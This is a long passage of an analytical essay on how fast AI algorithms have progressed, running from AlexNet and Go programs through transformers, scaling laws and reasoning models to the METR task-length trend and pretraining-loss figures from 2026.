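Large labelled datasets arrived with ImageNet, a collection of pictures that Fei-Fei Li's group presented in 2009. Its yearly contest provided 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. An answer counted as an error if the right category was not among the program's five best guesses. The winning programs used a shallow classifier and image features that researchers had designed by hand, and their error rates were 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011.

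In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Their entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, as the Netflix teams had averaged models. But a single network had an error rate of about 18%, so averaging does not explain the victory.

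AlexNet had eight layers of adjustable weights and used ReLUs. It also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network cannot rely on memorised combinations. Training one network took five to six days on two NVIDIA graphics cards, which the team programmed with CUDA.

Developers could now get better results by building bigger networks. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, to VGG16 of 2014, with 138 million. VGG16's first guess was right for 71% of pictures, up from 58% for AlexNet, and it used about 20 times as much computation per picture. The contest's winning error rate fell to about 12% in 2013, 7% in 2014 and under 4% in 2015. The 2015 improvement needed another new idea, residual connections, because plain networks became hard to train again beyond about 20 layers. Residual connections add a block's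 input to its output, which gives the gradient a direct path back.

### What the 44-fold saving leaves out

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured progress after AlexNet by training later networks until they matched its accuracy of 79.1% when allowed five guesses per picture. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and used half as much computation on each pass. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made computation 11 times cheaper. Much of the saving came from residual connections, sparser connections between units, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

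The measured saving in computation depends heavily on the target accuracy. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and the saving would have been 30-fold if training had ended there. The last 28 passes took 45% more computation and added 0.3 percentage points. When an old method is near its maximum accuracy, a slightly higher target makes the measured saving much larger. For a target of 92.9%, which the network ResNet-50 reached, the ratio has no finite value because this AlexNet never reaches that accuracy. A larger network of the same design would be more accurate, but Hernandez and Brown did not measure by how much.

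Their measurement also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's advance over earlier methods. They thought such new capabilities probably accounted for more progress than the savings they could measure, and might be worth a factor of 100 or more. Cotra's halving time comes mainly from their data, so it has the same gap.

### The Go back-test

Yudkowsky calculated that Cotra's halving time implied the methods of 2006 could play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. Chess might have made this seem reasonable. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that factors other than computing power explain only 12% of the variation in the strength of chess programs. But in a correlation of this kind, gains from better algorithms may be attributed to hardware that arrived at the same time.

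Go programs at first copied the design of chess programs, which search through possible moves and judge the resulting positions with a hand-written formula. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives GNU Go as an example and reports that this design did not work well enough. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves. The standard way to skip irrelevant moves reduces this, at best, to its square root, about 16. Looking one move further ahead therefore takes at least about 16 times the computation, and it does not improve the formula that judges the positions.

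In 2006 Go programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many partly random games to the end and concentrates on the moves that win most often. It turned computation into playing strength much better than earlier methods did. That year a program using it reached advanced amateur level, but only on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. In 2008 MoGo, which used the same method, ran on 800 processor cores of a Dutch supercomputer and beat the professional Kim Myungwan on the full board. MoGo had a head start of nine stones, the largest in common use.

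Nobody seems to have run Yudkowsky's test directly, but DeepMind's ratings from 2016 allow a rough estimate. DeepMind rated Fuego, an open-source program that used Monte Carlo tree search, at 1,148 points, AlphaGo on one machine at 2,890, and Fan Hui, the professional AlphaGo had beaten, at 2,908. AlphaGo's machine had eight GPUs and could do perhaps 100 times as much arithmetic as Fuego's. Fuego would need a 1,600-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings, to have 16 times AlphaGo's computation. If each doubling adds 100 points, Fuego would reach about 2,200. It would still be 700 points behind Fan Hui and win fewer than 2% of their games.

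Closing that gap would take seven more doublings, for a total of about 2,000 times AlphaGo's computation. The real figure is probably higher, since the gains from each doubling shrank as programs searched more, and Fuego was newer than 2006. Hernandez and Brown similarly guessed that DQN, a 2013 network for simple video games, could easily need 1,000 times as much computation or more to reach AlphaGo's level.

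Yudkowsky was right that a factor of 8 to 16 is far too low. The estimate does not rule out the 20,000 to 59,000 that follows from Epoch AI's faster rate of progress. It also leaves out the computation used for training. DeepMind spent several weeks training AlphaGo's networks on 50 GPUs, and the programs of 2006 had almost no way to use computation like that before a game began.

### The case that cheap computation was enough

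The opposing view is that neural networks were decades old and only needed faster hardware. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says AlexNet looks strikingly like LeNet, LeCun's network of the 1990s, with dropout and ReLUs as important improvements. It attributes the slow adoption of such networks partly to a lack of efficient computing tools. By a rough count of operations, training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, some 200,000 times as much as training LeNet.

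The best evidence for this view dates from 2010, when Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland trained ordinary deep networks on a graphics card with plain backpropagation and no pretraining, ReLUs or convolutional structure. With many distorted copies of the training digits, they got an error rate of 0.35% on the same handwriting test, slightly better than the best convolutional network in Bengio and LeCun's table. The AlexNet paper reports that a small network learned about six times as fast with ReLUs as with an older activation function, a speedup that more hardware could also provide.

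But the computation was not entirely out of reach in 2006. At its peak speed of 47 billion FLOP per second, the fast Intel chip of that year would have needed about four months to train AlexNet, or perhaps a year in practice. A laboratory with a few dozen of these chips could have done it in weeks if its programmers had managed to divide the work, but it would not have had ImageNet or a good reason to try. Cheap GPUs mattered partly because they let researchers run many experiments, as Shulman's argument suggests.

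Cheap computation also became available to every method at once. Researchers could run SVMs and nearest-neighbour programs on GPUs, but these did not produce a comparable improvement in image recognition. Faster hardware explains much of the timing of deep learning's success, but not why deep networks made better use of it than other methods did.

### The four tests

Progress in image recognition had nearly stalled before deep learning. The best error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by about two percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and the 2012 runner-up did no better than the 2011 winner. Shallow methods were also limited by the number of templates they needed for varied images.

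The mechanism changed for the field as a whole, because networks learned their own features instead of using ones that researchers had designed. It changed much less for people who already worked on convolutional networks, who kept the basic design and training method and added a few improvements.

Deep learning cut the error rate by about ten percentage points in one year, and progress was faster afterward, with the rate falling by about three-quarters over the next three years. Larger networks now gave better results, so developers had a reason to spend more on computation. The training compute of leading systems had already begun to grow faster around 2010.

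The result of the fourth test depends on which old method is considered. Template matchers could not have caught up with modestly more resources, and the Go programs of 2006 would have needed thousands of times as much computation. The neural networks of the 1990s might have come close with the hardware and data of 2012, as Cireșan's results suggest. Deep learning was a shift in Yudkowsky's sense because it replaced the methods most researchers used, even though its main ingredients were old.

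## The transformer and scaling laws, 2017 to 2022

By 2012 developers could improve an image-recognition program by building a larger network. This was harder for language, because the leading design of the mid-2010s, the LSTM, had to read a text one step at a time. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published the transformer, which processes every position of a text at once, and within a few years nearly all leading language models used it. The size of this shift depends on the scale of the models compared. In experiments on very small models, the transformer needs about an eighth of the LSTM's training compute, while at the scale of recent models the saving is probably a factor of hundreds or more.

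### How the two networks read a sentence

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The dogs in the garden", for example, "are" is a better guess than "is", because the subject is "dogs". To predict "are", the network has to carry information about the subject across the three words that follow it.

LSTM stands for "long short-term memory". Sepp Hochreiter, who had analysed the vanishing-gradient problem, published the design with Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997. The network's memory is a list of numbers, and it updates each number whenever it reads a token. In the version that became standard, the rule is

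new memory = f × old memory + i × new information

The factors f and i, called gates, lie between 0 and 1, and the network calculates them from the current token and its own previous output. If f stays near 1 for a number that records a plural subject, the network still has that number when it reaches the verb. Gradients along this path also shrink very little, because each step only multiplies them by f.

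The drawback is that the computer cannot calculate the memory after "garden" until it has calculated the memory after "the". A text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive steps, however many processors are available. Developers can keep a GPU busier by training on many texts at once, but each text still takes just as many steps. The memory also has a fixed size, so a long text has to fit into the same list of numbers as a short one.

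A transformer uses an operation called attention in place of a running memory. For each token, it calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, which gives a score s for each key. It turns each score into a weight, e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the scores, and uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values.

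If the scores for "garden" are 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1 for the five words from "The" to "garden", their exponentials are 1, 20.1, 1, 1 and 2.7, which add up to 25.8. "Dogs" gets 78% of the weight, "garden" 11% and each of the other words 4%. Information about the subject reaches "garden" in one step, and would do so even from 500 words away. A small ordinary network then processes each token separately, and the model repeats both operations through many layers. Because an average ignores word order, developers have to add information about each token's position.

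During training the whole text is known in advance, so a transformer can process all the tokens in parallel. The queries form one matrix and the keys another, and a single matrix multiplication produces all the attention scores. Matrix multiplication is the kind of work GPUs and TPUs do best.

The drawback is that a transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, whereas an LSTM's work only doubles. A transformer also still generates text one token at a time.

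### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a transformer's error falls in a regular way as developers add computation, over many orders of magnitude. A simple scaling law for training compute C is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the log-perplexity, or average error in predicting the next token. E is the part no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the error falls.

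In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues fitted such laws to both designs. In their 2026 revision, a modern transformer's error follows 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093) and an LSTM's follows 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067). Ten times as much computation therefore removes 19% of the transformer's avoidable error and 14% of the LSTM's. This difference compounds, so halving the avoidable error takes about 1,700 times as much computation with a transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM.

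Researchers usually express such an advantage as a compute-equivalent gain, a single factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method. Gundlach and colleagues instead define the gain as a function f(C), where the old method with compute C reaches the same error as the new method with compute C / f(C). Setting the two fitted laws equal makes f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, so a hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute raises the gain by a factor of 3.6. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

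### The Chinchilla rule

Developers also have to decide how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text, because training a transformer with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in training compute, C, on model size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that N and D should grow in about equal proportion, with roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, on about the same training compute.

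Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the error as

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For a budget of 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's recommendation gives about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, for an error of 2.23. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same budget gives 9 billion parameters and 183 billion tokens, for an error of 2.15. Under the formula, Kaplan's division uses 3.4 times as much computation as the best division would need to reach 2.23.

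This gain also depends on scale. The expression that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the formula gives almost no advantage at 10^18 FLOP and a factor of about 7 at 10^23. Kaplan and colleagues had worked with small models, for which their advice was nearly right. Later researchers traced the error partly to parameters that Kaplan's team had left out of the count and to a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of training.

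### Small gains from most changes

To find out which inventions mattered, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that replace one part of a model with an older version and measure how much more computation it then needs. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 50,000 times smaller than GPT-3. The model needed 1.87 times as much computation when the normalisation step, which rescales signals, came after each block, as in older designs, instead of before it. It needed 1.44 times as much with an older way of encoding positions and 1.17 times as much with an older activation function. Different schedules for reducing the size of training steps changed the computation needed by less than 5%.

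Together, the changes they tested came to less than a factor of 10. From other people's experiments, they estimated that mixture-of-experts designs contributed no more than a factor of 2.

The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate results for four improvements made since 2017 gives an expected 3.55-fold loss of efficiency from undoing them, but undoing all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. Studies that add up the gains from single inventions will therefore tend to overstate progress.

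### A gain that grows with scale

The comparison between LSTMs and transformers gave a different result. The team trained both on the same web text at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers. A model with an error of 5.3 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 0.5%, and one with an error of 4.4 typically gave it 1.2%.

| Gain of a modern transformer over an LSTM | 2025 version | 2026 revision |
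|---|---|---|
| At an error of 5.3 | 6.3 times | 7.9 times |
| At an error of 4.4 | 26 times | 29 times |
| Extrapolated total by 2023 | 6,930 times | 3,360 times |
| Share of that total from two changes, on a log scale | 89% | 88% |

The gain is a factor of about 77 at the compute of leading models in 2017, which was about 2 × 10^18 FLOP on the team's trend line. The two changes in the last row, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for 88% of the total gain of 3,360 on a log scale. That is a factor of about 1,300, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for everything else. The Chinchilla rule accounts for a factor of 3 or 4 of the 1,300, and the transformer accounts for the rest.

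The small-scale measurements changed little between the two versions, but the extrapolated total halved. The total is sensitive to the two exponents because the extrapolation is steep. If the gap between them were up to 25% narrower or wider, with both curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's newsletter calls the step from these experiments to 10^23 FLOP a heroic extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, so a company could check much of that range very cheaply.

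The LSTM may also be capable of a better score. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs. Turning off dropout, which was part of the standard LSTM recipe in 2017, reduced one LSTM's error from 6.5 to 5.9. Another such discovery could narrow the gap or change the exponent.

Other studies found mixed results. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also had the steeper scaling law in speech, but Bansal and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids differed little in translation. Kaplan and colleagues suggested a reason for a growing gap in ordinary text. Their LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but stopped improving after roughly 100 tokens. Gundlach's team used passages of 128 tokens, so their experiments may understate the transformer's advantage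 on long documents.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law to published results from 231 models, letting the effective amounts of data and parameters grow with the year of publication. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed error halved about every eight months. With a halving time of seven and a half months, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 (2^14.4) from 2014 to 2023.

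The team warned against taking this number literally. They had not directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain, and their 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months. At 22 months, the gain over nine years would be only 30-fold. Parker Whitfill has since argued that the method is biased because it treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Developers with the most computation may also have the best algorithms, in which case the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other.

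Gundlach and colleagues say that the study by Ho and colleagues found a 60-fold gain from switching to the transformer, but neither version of the paper makes that estimate. The first version, from March 2024, puts the gain at 7.2-fold (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), and the version published at the NeurIPS conference raises it to 9.6-fold (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). The 60 probably comes from a Hernandez and Brown result quoted in the paper, that a transformer matched a 2014 translation network with 61 times less computation. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* equates the gain from the transformer to almost two years of progress at the average rate, and the gain from the Chinchilla rule to another 8 to 16 months.

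The two studies differ by a factor of less than 7 on total progress but by far more on the transformer's share, mainly because of how Ho's team built their model. They assumed that a transformer lowers the avoidable error by a fixed percentage, which in a power law is equivalent to multiplying computation by about the same factor at every scale. The first version of their model gives a factor of 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^25. Any advantage that grew with computation would have appeared in their results as steady progress over time, because computation grew steadily over the same years. Historical data can hardly separate these two explanations, but experiments can. This is a reason to trust Gundlach's team on the direction of the effect, even if their total is far off.

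### The outcome of the GPT-2 back-test

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky calculated that if the computation needed for a given result halved every two years, pre-2017 methods could have matched GPT-2 with twice its computation. He relied on intuition to judge this absurd, but several estimates can now be used instead.

| Basis | Extra computation for the older method |
|---|---|
| Cotra's progress rate, with a halving time of two years | 2 times |
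| Small models, at an error of 5.3 | 7.9 times |
| Statistical fit by Ho and colleagues, both versions | 7 to 10 times |
| Progress of 3 times a year for two years | 9 times |
| Translation, 2014 network against 2017 transformer | 61 times |
| Extrapolation to 2017 compute | 77 times |
| Extrapolation to GPT-2's compute, roughly 10^21 FLOP | about 600 times |

The last row comes from the fitted laws for an LSTM and a 2017-type transformer, so it is as uncertain as the extrapolation, but even the lowest measured figure is more than three times Cotra's. Yudkowsky was right about the factor of 2. The faster rate of 3 times a year, which made the back-test look less damaging, holds only if the transformer's advantage barely grows with scale.

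GPT-2 cost something like $40,000 to train, so training an LSTM with 600 times as much compute would have cost around $25 million, which OpenAI or Google could have afforded in 2019. But the FLOP count leaves out that LSTMs make poor use of parallel chips, so the training would probably have taken impractically long.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

A gain that grows with scale also makes "the rate of algorithmic progress" ambiguous. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a new modern transformer with a mixture-of-experts design every year, changing only the amount of computation, which increases each time.

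Although nobody has invented anything since the first of these models, they become 63% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, because each increase in scale widens the gap between the two designs. Over ten years, that compounds to a factor of about 130. An equally correct measurement, against a transformer without mixture of experts, shows progress of 0% a year, because every model in the series is twice as efficient as that baseline.

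A forecaster who extends the 63% into the future is therefore predicting how badly an LSTM would do, which is little guide to what developers will discover next year. The same problem affects Hernandez and Brown's figures for progress since AlexNet.

### Better text

Much of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from better training text. The AI researcher Beren points out that the Chinese model Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and credits larger and more carefully targeted datasets. Epoch AI's newsletter raises a similar suspicion by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the changes in its design do not look large enough to explain that.

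An experiment from September 2026 separated the two factors by combining seven public model recipes, from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo 2's in 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. It scored the trained models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At 10^19 FLOP, newer text contributed a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes a factor of 3.7.

This is compatible with the ablations, because every recipe in the experiment was already a transformer. The experiment therefore left out the largest change in Gundlach's account and found modest gains from the rest. Gundlach's team trained every model on the same text, so they could not have seen a gain from better data. In a reply under Beren's post, one of Gundlach's co-authors denied that data must explain the gap between the team's total and 22,000, and added that error on a fixed text does not reflect many changes that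 make models more useful.

The factor of 12 may overstate the benefit of better text for larger models. The largest runs used about a hundredth of GPT-2's computation, and small models probably benefit most from clean text because they have little capacity to waste. Models also score better when their training text resembles the tests. A collection called the Pile did worse than its predecessor, perhaps because it includes patents, legal opinions and parliamentary records that are little help with general questions. The gains from text and recipe overlapped. Changing both together improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44-fold.

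Recipes may matter more than a factor of 3.7 suggests, because much of the work on them went into keeping very large training runs from failing. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP shows almost none of that benefit.

### What happens if computing stops growing

If the largest gains appear only at scale, a limit on computing power would also slow algorithmic progress. The estimated gain over an LSTM rose from a factor of 77 in 2017 to 3,360 in 2023, a 44-fold increase. If leading models had stayed at their 2017 compute, the Chinchilla rule would have contributed almost nothing to that increase, and the other changes together would have contributed less than a factor of 3.

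The 63% a year figure assumes that training compute grows 4.2-fold annually. If compute grew by only 49% a year, the recent rate of improvement in price-performance, the same relation would give about 15%. The forecasts that Alexander examined multiply growth in computing by algorithmic progress as if the two were independent, but both would fall when spending on chips levels off, as it may around 2030. Gains that only appear at scale would also favour the companies with the most chips.

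Better data is one way around this limit, and it may not need more computation. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, partly through training in step-by-step reasoning, which none of these estimates covers. Researchers could also find a method that works far better at the present scale. The newsletter's author, who co-wrote the 22,000-fold estimate, thinks this is probably hard because people have always been looking for such methods. Testing ideas also takes computation, since many that look good in small models fail in large ones.

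### The four tests

The case for a paradigm shift is weaker for the transformer than for image recognition in 2012, because in 2017 the error of LSTMs still fell with more computation. The limits LSTMs had reached were practical: training took too many consecutive steps, and extra context soon stopped helping.

The transformer changed the mechanism by replacing the step-by-step memory of recurrent networks with attention. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014, so the transformer's novelty was removing the recurrence. Training still relied on gradient descent and backpropagation. The Chinchilla rule kept the same mechanism and changed only how a given amount of compute was divided between model size and training data.

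On the third test, the transformer probably brought an advantage that grows as developers scale up. If the fitted exponents hold, it changed how fast error falls with each increase in computation. The later refinements brought one-time gains, most of them small.

Whether an LSTM could have matched a transformer with modestly more resources depends on the year. A patient researcher could have made up the factor of 8 on a small model, but matching GPT-2 would have taken a large company's money. By 2023 the factor for the two main changes was over 1,000, and GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so an LSTM of the same quality would have cost at least $100 billion. The transformer became a paradigm shift only through later growth in computing, and a buyer in 2017 could reasonably have judged it a useful improvement.

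## Reasoning models and the faster progress since 2024

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024 developers have put much more effort into a later stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. The resulting reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and several measures of AI ability have risen about twice as fast since these models appeared. Pretraining then sped up in 2026, which makes it harder to tell how much reasoning contributed to the faster progress.

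### Working before answering

A model that answers a question at once has to find the answer in a single pass through its layers, which takes the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps first. Asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both, it writes that there are 33 multiples of 3, 19 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both, and then calculates 33 + 19 − 2 × 6 = 40. Every token it writes takes another pass through the network, and attention lets each pass use the results already written. Since a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token, 10,000 tokens of working take 100 times as much computation as a 100-token answer.

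In training, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. Suppose two of eight attempts reach the right answer, 40. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. To train its model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek subtracted the average from each reward and divided the result by the standard deviation, which here gives +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Gradient descent then makes the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

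Habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a result, become more common during training without anyone having to show the model how to reason. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time solves the whole problem 35% of the time, but if it catches and corrects half of its errors, that rises to 60%.

OpenAI published the first curves of accuracy against computation in September 2024, with its model o1. Accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation, whether OpenAI used it for reinforcement learning or for longer answers. GPT-4o, which answered without long reasoning, solved 12% of the 2024 problems. o1 solved 74% in one attempt and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed a similar rise, from 15.6% to 71%, in a version of R1 trained only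 by reinforcement learning after pretraining. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although DeepSeek had not asked for longer ones.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) still reports gains that follow the logarithm of computation, so each further gain of the same size takes a constant multiple of the computation needed for the last. Reinforcement learning is also inefficient, because a right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information, even for an attempt 10,000 tokens long, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that AI companies have played down the shift from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning, which is much less efficient.

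### The price of a tenfold gain

Ho and Berg, of Epoch AI, estimated in 2025 that reasoning improved benchmark results about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Ho and colleagues used a statistical fit to estimate a similar gain, 7- to 10-fold, for the transformer.

But much of the computation for reasoning recurs with every answer. Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters and took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain. Ten times as much pretraining would add 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, once. Adding 10,000 tokens of reasoning to an answer takes 4 × 10^15 FLOP every time, so after 45 billion answers the reasoning has used more computation than the extra pretraining would have. A service that answers a billion questions a day would reach that point in a month and a half, or slightly later because the larger model would also use more computation per answer. Reasoning is therefore an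 efficient use of chips for a hard problem that someone needs to solve once, but not for routine questions.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

If reasoning had brought only a tenfold gain, progress should have jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures to test whether this happened.

| Measure | What it is based on | Faster progress? |
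|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores on many benchmarks, merged into one scale | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Length of the software tasks a model completes half the time | Yes |
| Combined maths index | Problems from school contests to research level | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Programming tasks with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

On the maths index, for example, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One extra unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. "Twice as fast" therefore means that the logarithm of the odds of a right answer rises twice as fast, which need not make the models twice as useful.

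The team fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. They repeatedly fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. On three measures, the best predictions overall came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test gives stronger evidence that progress sped up than it gives for any particular rate.

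The evidence about what caused the speedup is weaker. Epoch AI points out that longer answers, more reinforcement learning and more computation at answering time all arrived within a few months of each other. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also estimates that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, but OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until September. Either the estimated date is off by some months, which is easy with so few models, or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

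WeirdML V2 may have missed the acceleration because developers had not trained their models for its unusual restrictions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break could be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning should help most because a program can check the answer. Progress on other work may have sped up less.

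### METR's task lengths

METR times people on each task and then gives the tasks to AI models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original collection included 66 small steps that take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds, and that its longest tasks were research problems that take an expert eight hours. METR fits a curve on which a model's odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles, and reports the length at which the odds are even, or a 50% chance. The curve also gives lengths for other success rates. If doubling the length halves the odds, for example, the 80% length is a quarter of the 50% length, because 80% means odds of four to one.

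METR's first results showed the 50% length doubling about every seven months from 2019, or growing 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised the tasks in January 2026, its results showed the length doubling about every three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025, or growing 11-fold a year. Figures that Lee collected show the same change.

| Model | Release | 50% task length | Doubling time since previous row |
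|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The estimate in the last row is the least certain, because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that were hard enough to set an upper bound on its ability. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were becoming harder to measure.

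In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the tasks and to the people METR timed. Programs score every task, none of the tasks involves working with or against anyone else, and very few punish mistakes. The people were very few and came largely from METR's own circle. Most of these problems affect the level of the graph more than its slope. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, the doubling time would stay the same. It would change only if the error grew with task length, which is possible because longer jobs usually depend more on other people and on judgement. METR's *Notes* report a related problem with another benchmark, where maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that passed the automatic tests.

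The slope of the METR trend is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. From June to October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the extrapolated trend. The OpenAI figures cover only five months, but they are direct evidence about growth outside a benchmark, and they suggest that the acceleration is smaller on messy work.

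Higher spending could also distort the trend, because a model that uses more computation on a long task costs more to run. If the cost of an attempt doubled faster than the task length, continuing the trend would soon become unaffordable. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that higher spending per attempt accounts for little of the recent progress.

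### Pretraining loss in 2026

Reasoning models appeared just as pretraining seemed to be reaching its limits. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cited increasing evidence that "the pretraining paradigm is ending". OpenAI's record of pretraining loss (log-perplexity) fits that claim until the end of 2025 but contradicts it afterwards.

Cotra, who had by then moved to METR, fitted two straight lines to the record with Denain and Cunningham in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

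The amount of extra computation needed to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 depends on the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove. OpenAI does not know this floor. Under the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for transformers, the reduction takes about 6 times the computation if the floor is zero, 100 times if it is 0.5 and 860 times if it is 0.6. These numbers are rough because the exponent comes from small models and ordinary web text, but they show that a small fall in loss can represent a very large improvement.

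The sevenfold figure also depends on the slow years before it. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 in about a year. It then took a little under four years to fall another 0.15, from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, so pretraining progress slowed to an average of 0.04 a year.

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, makes roughly this objection to METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply its saved-up ideas to chips it had been unable to use well. On this account, progress is fast in 2026 because OpenAI is catching up, and the steep line should flatten once it has.

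Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) criticises loss mainly as a basis for the limit on AI development that OpenAI had proposed. It argues that loss ignores reinforcement learning, that companies could game it, and that limiting it would push them towards even more reinforcement learning. For the historical record, the omission of reinforcement learning matters a great deal, while gaming matters less because a company has little reason to game a number it keeps private. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

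| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
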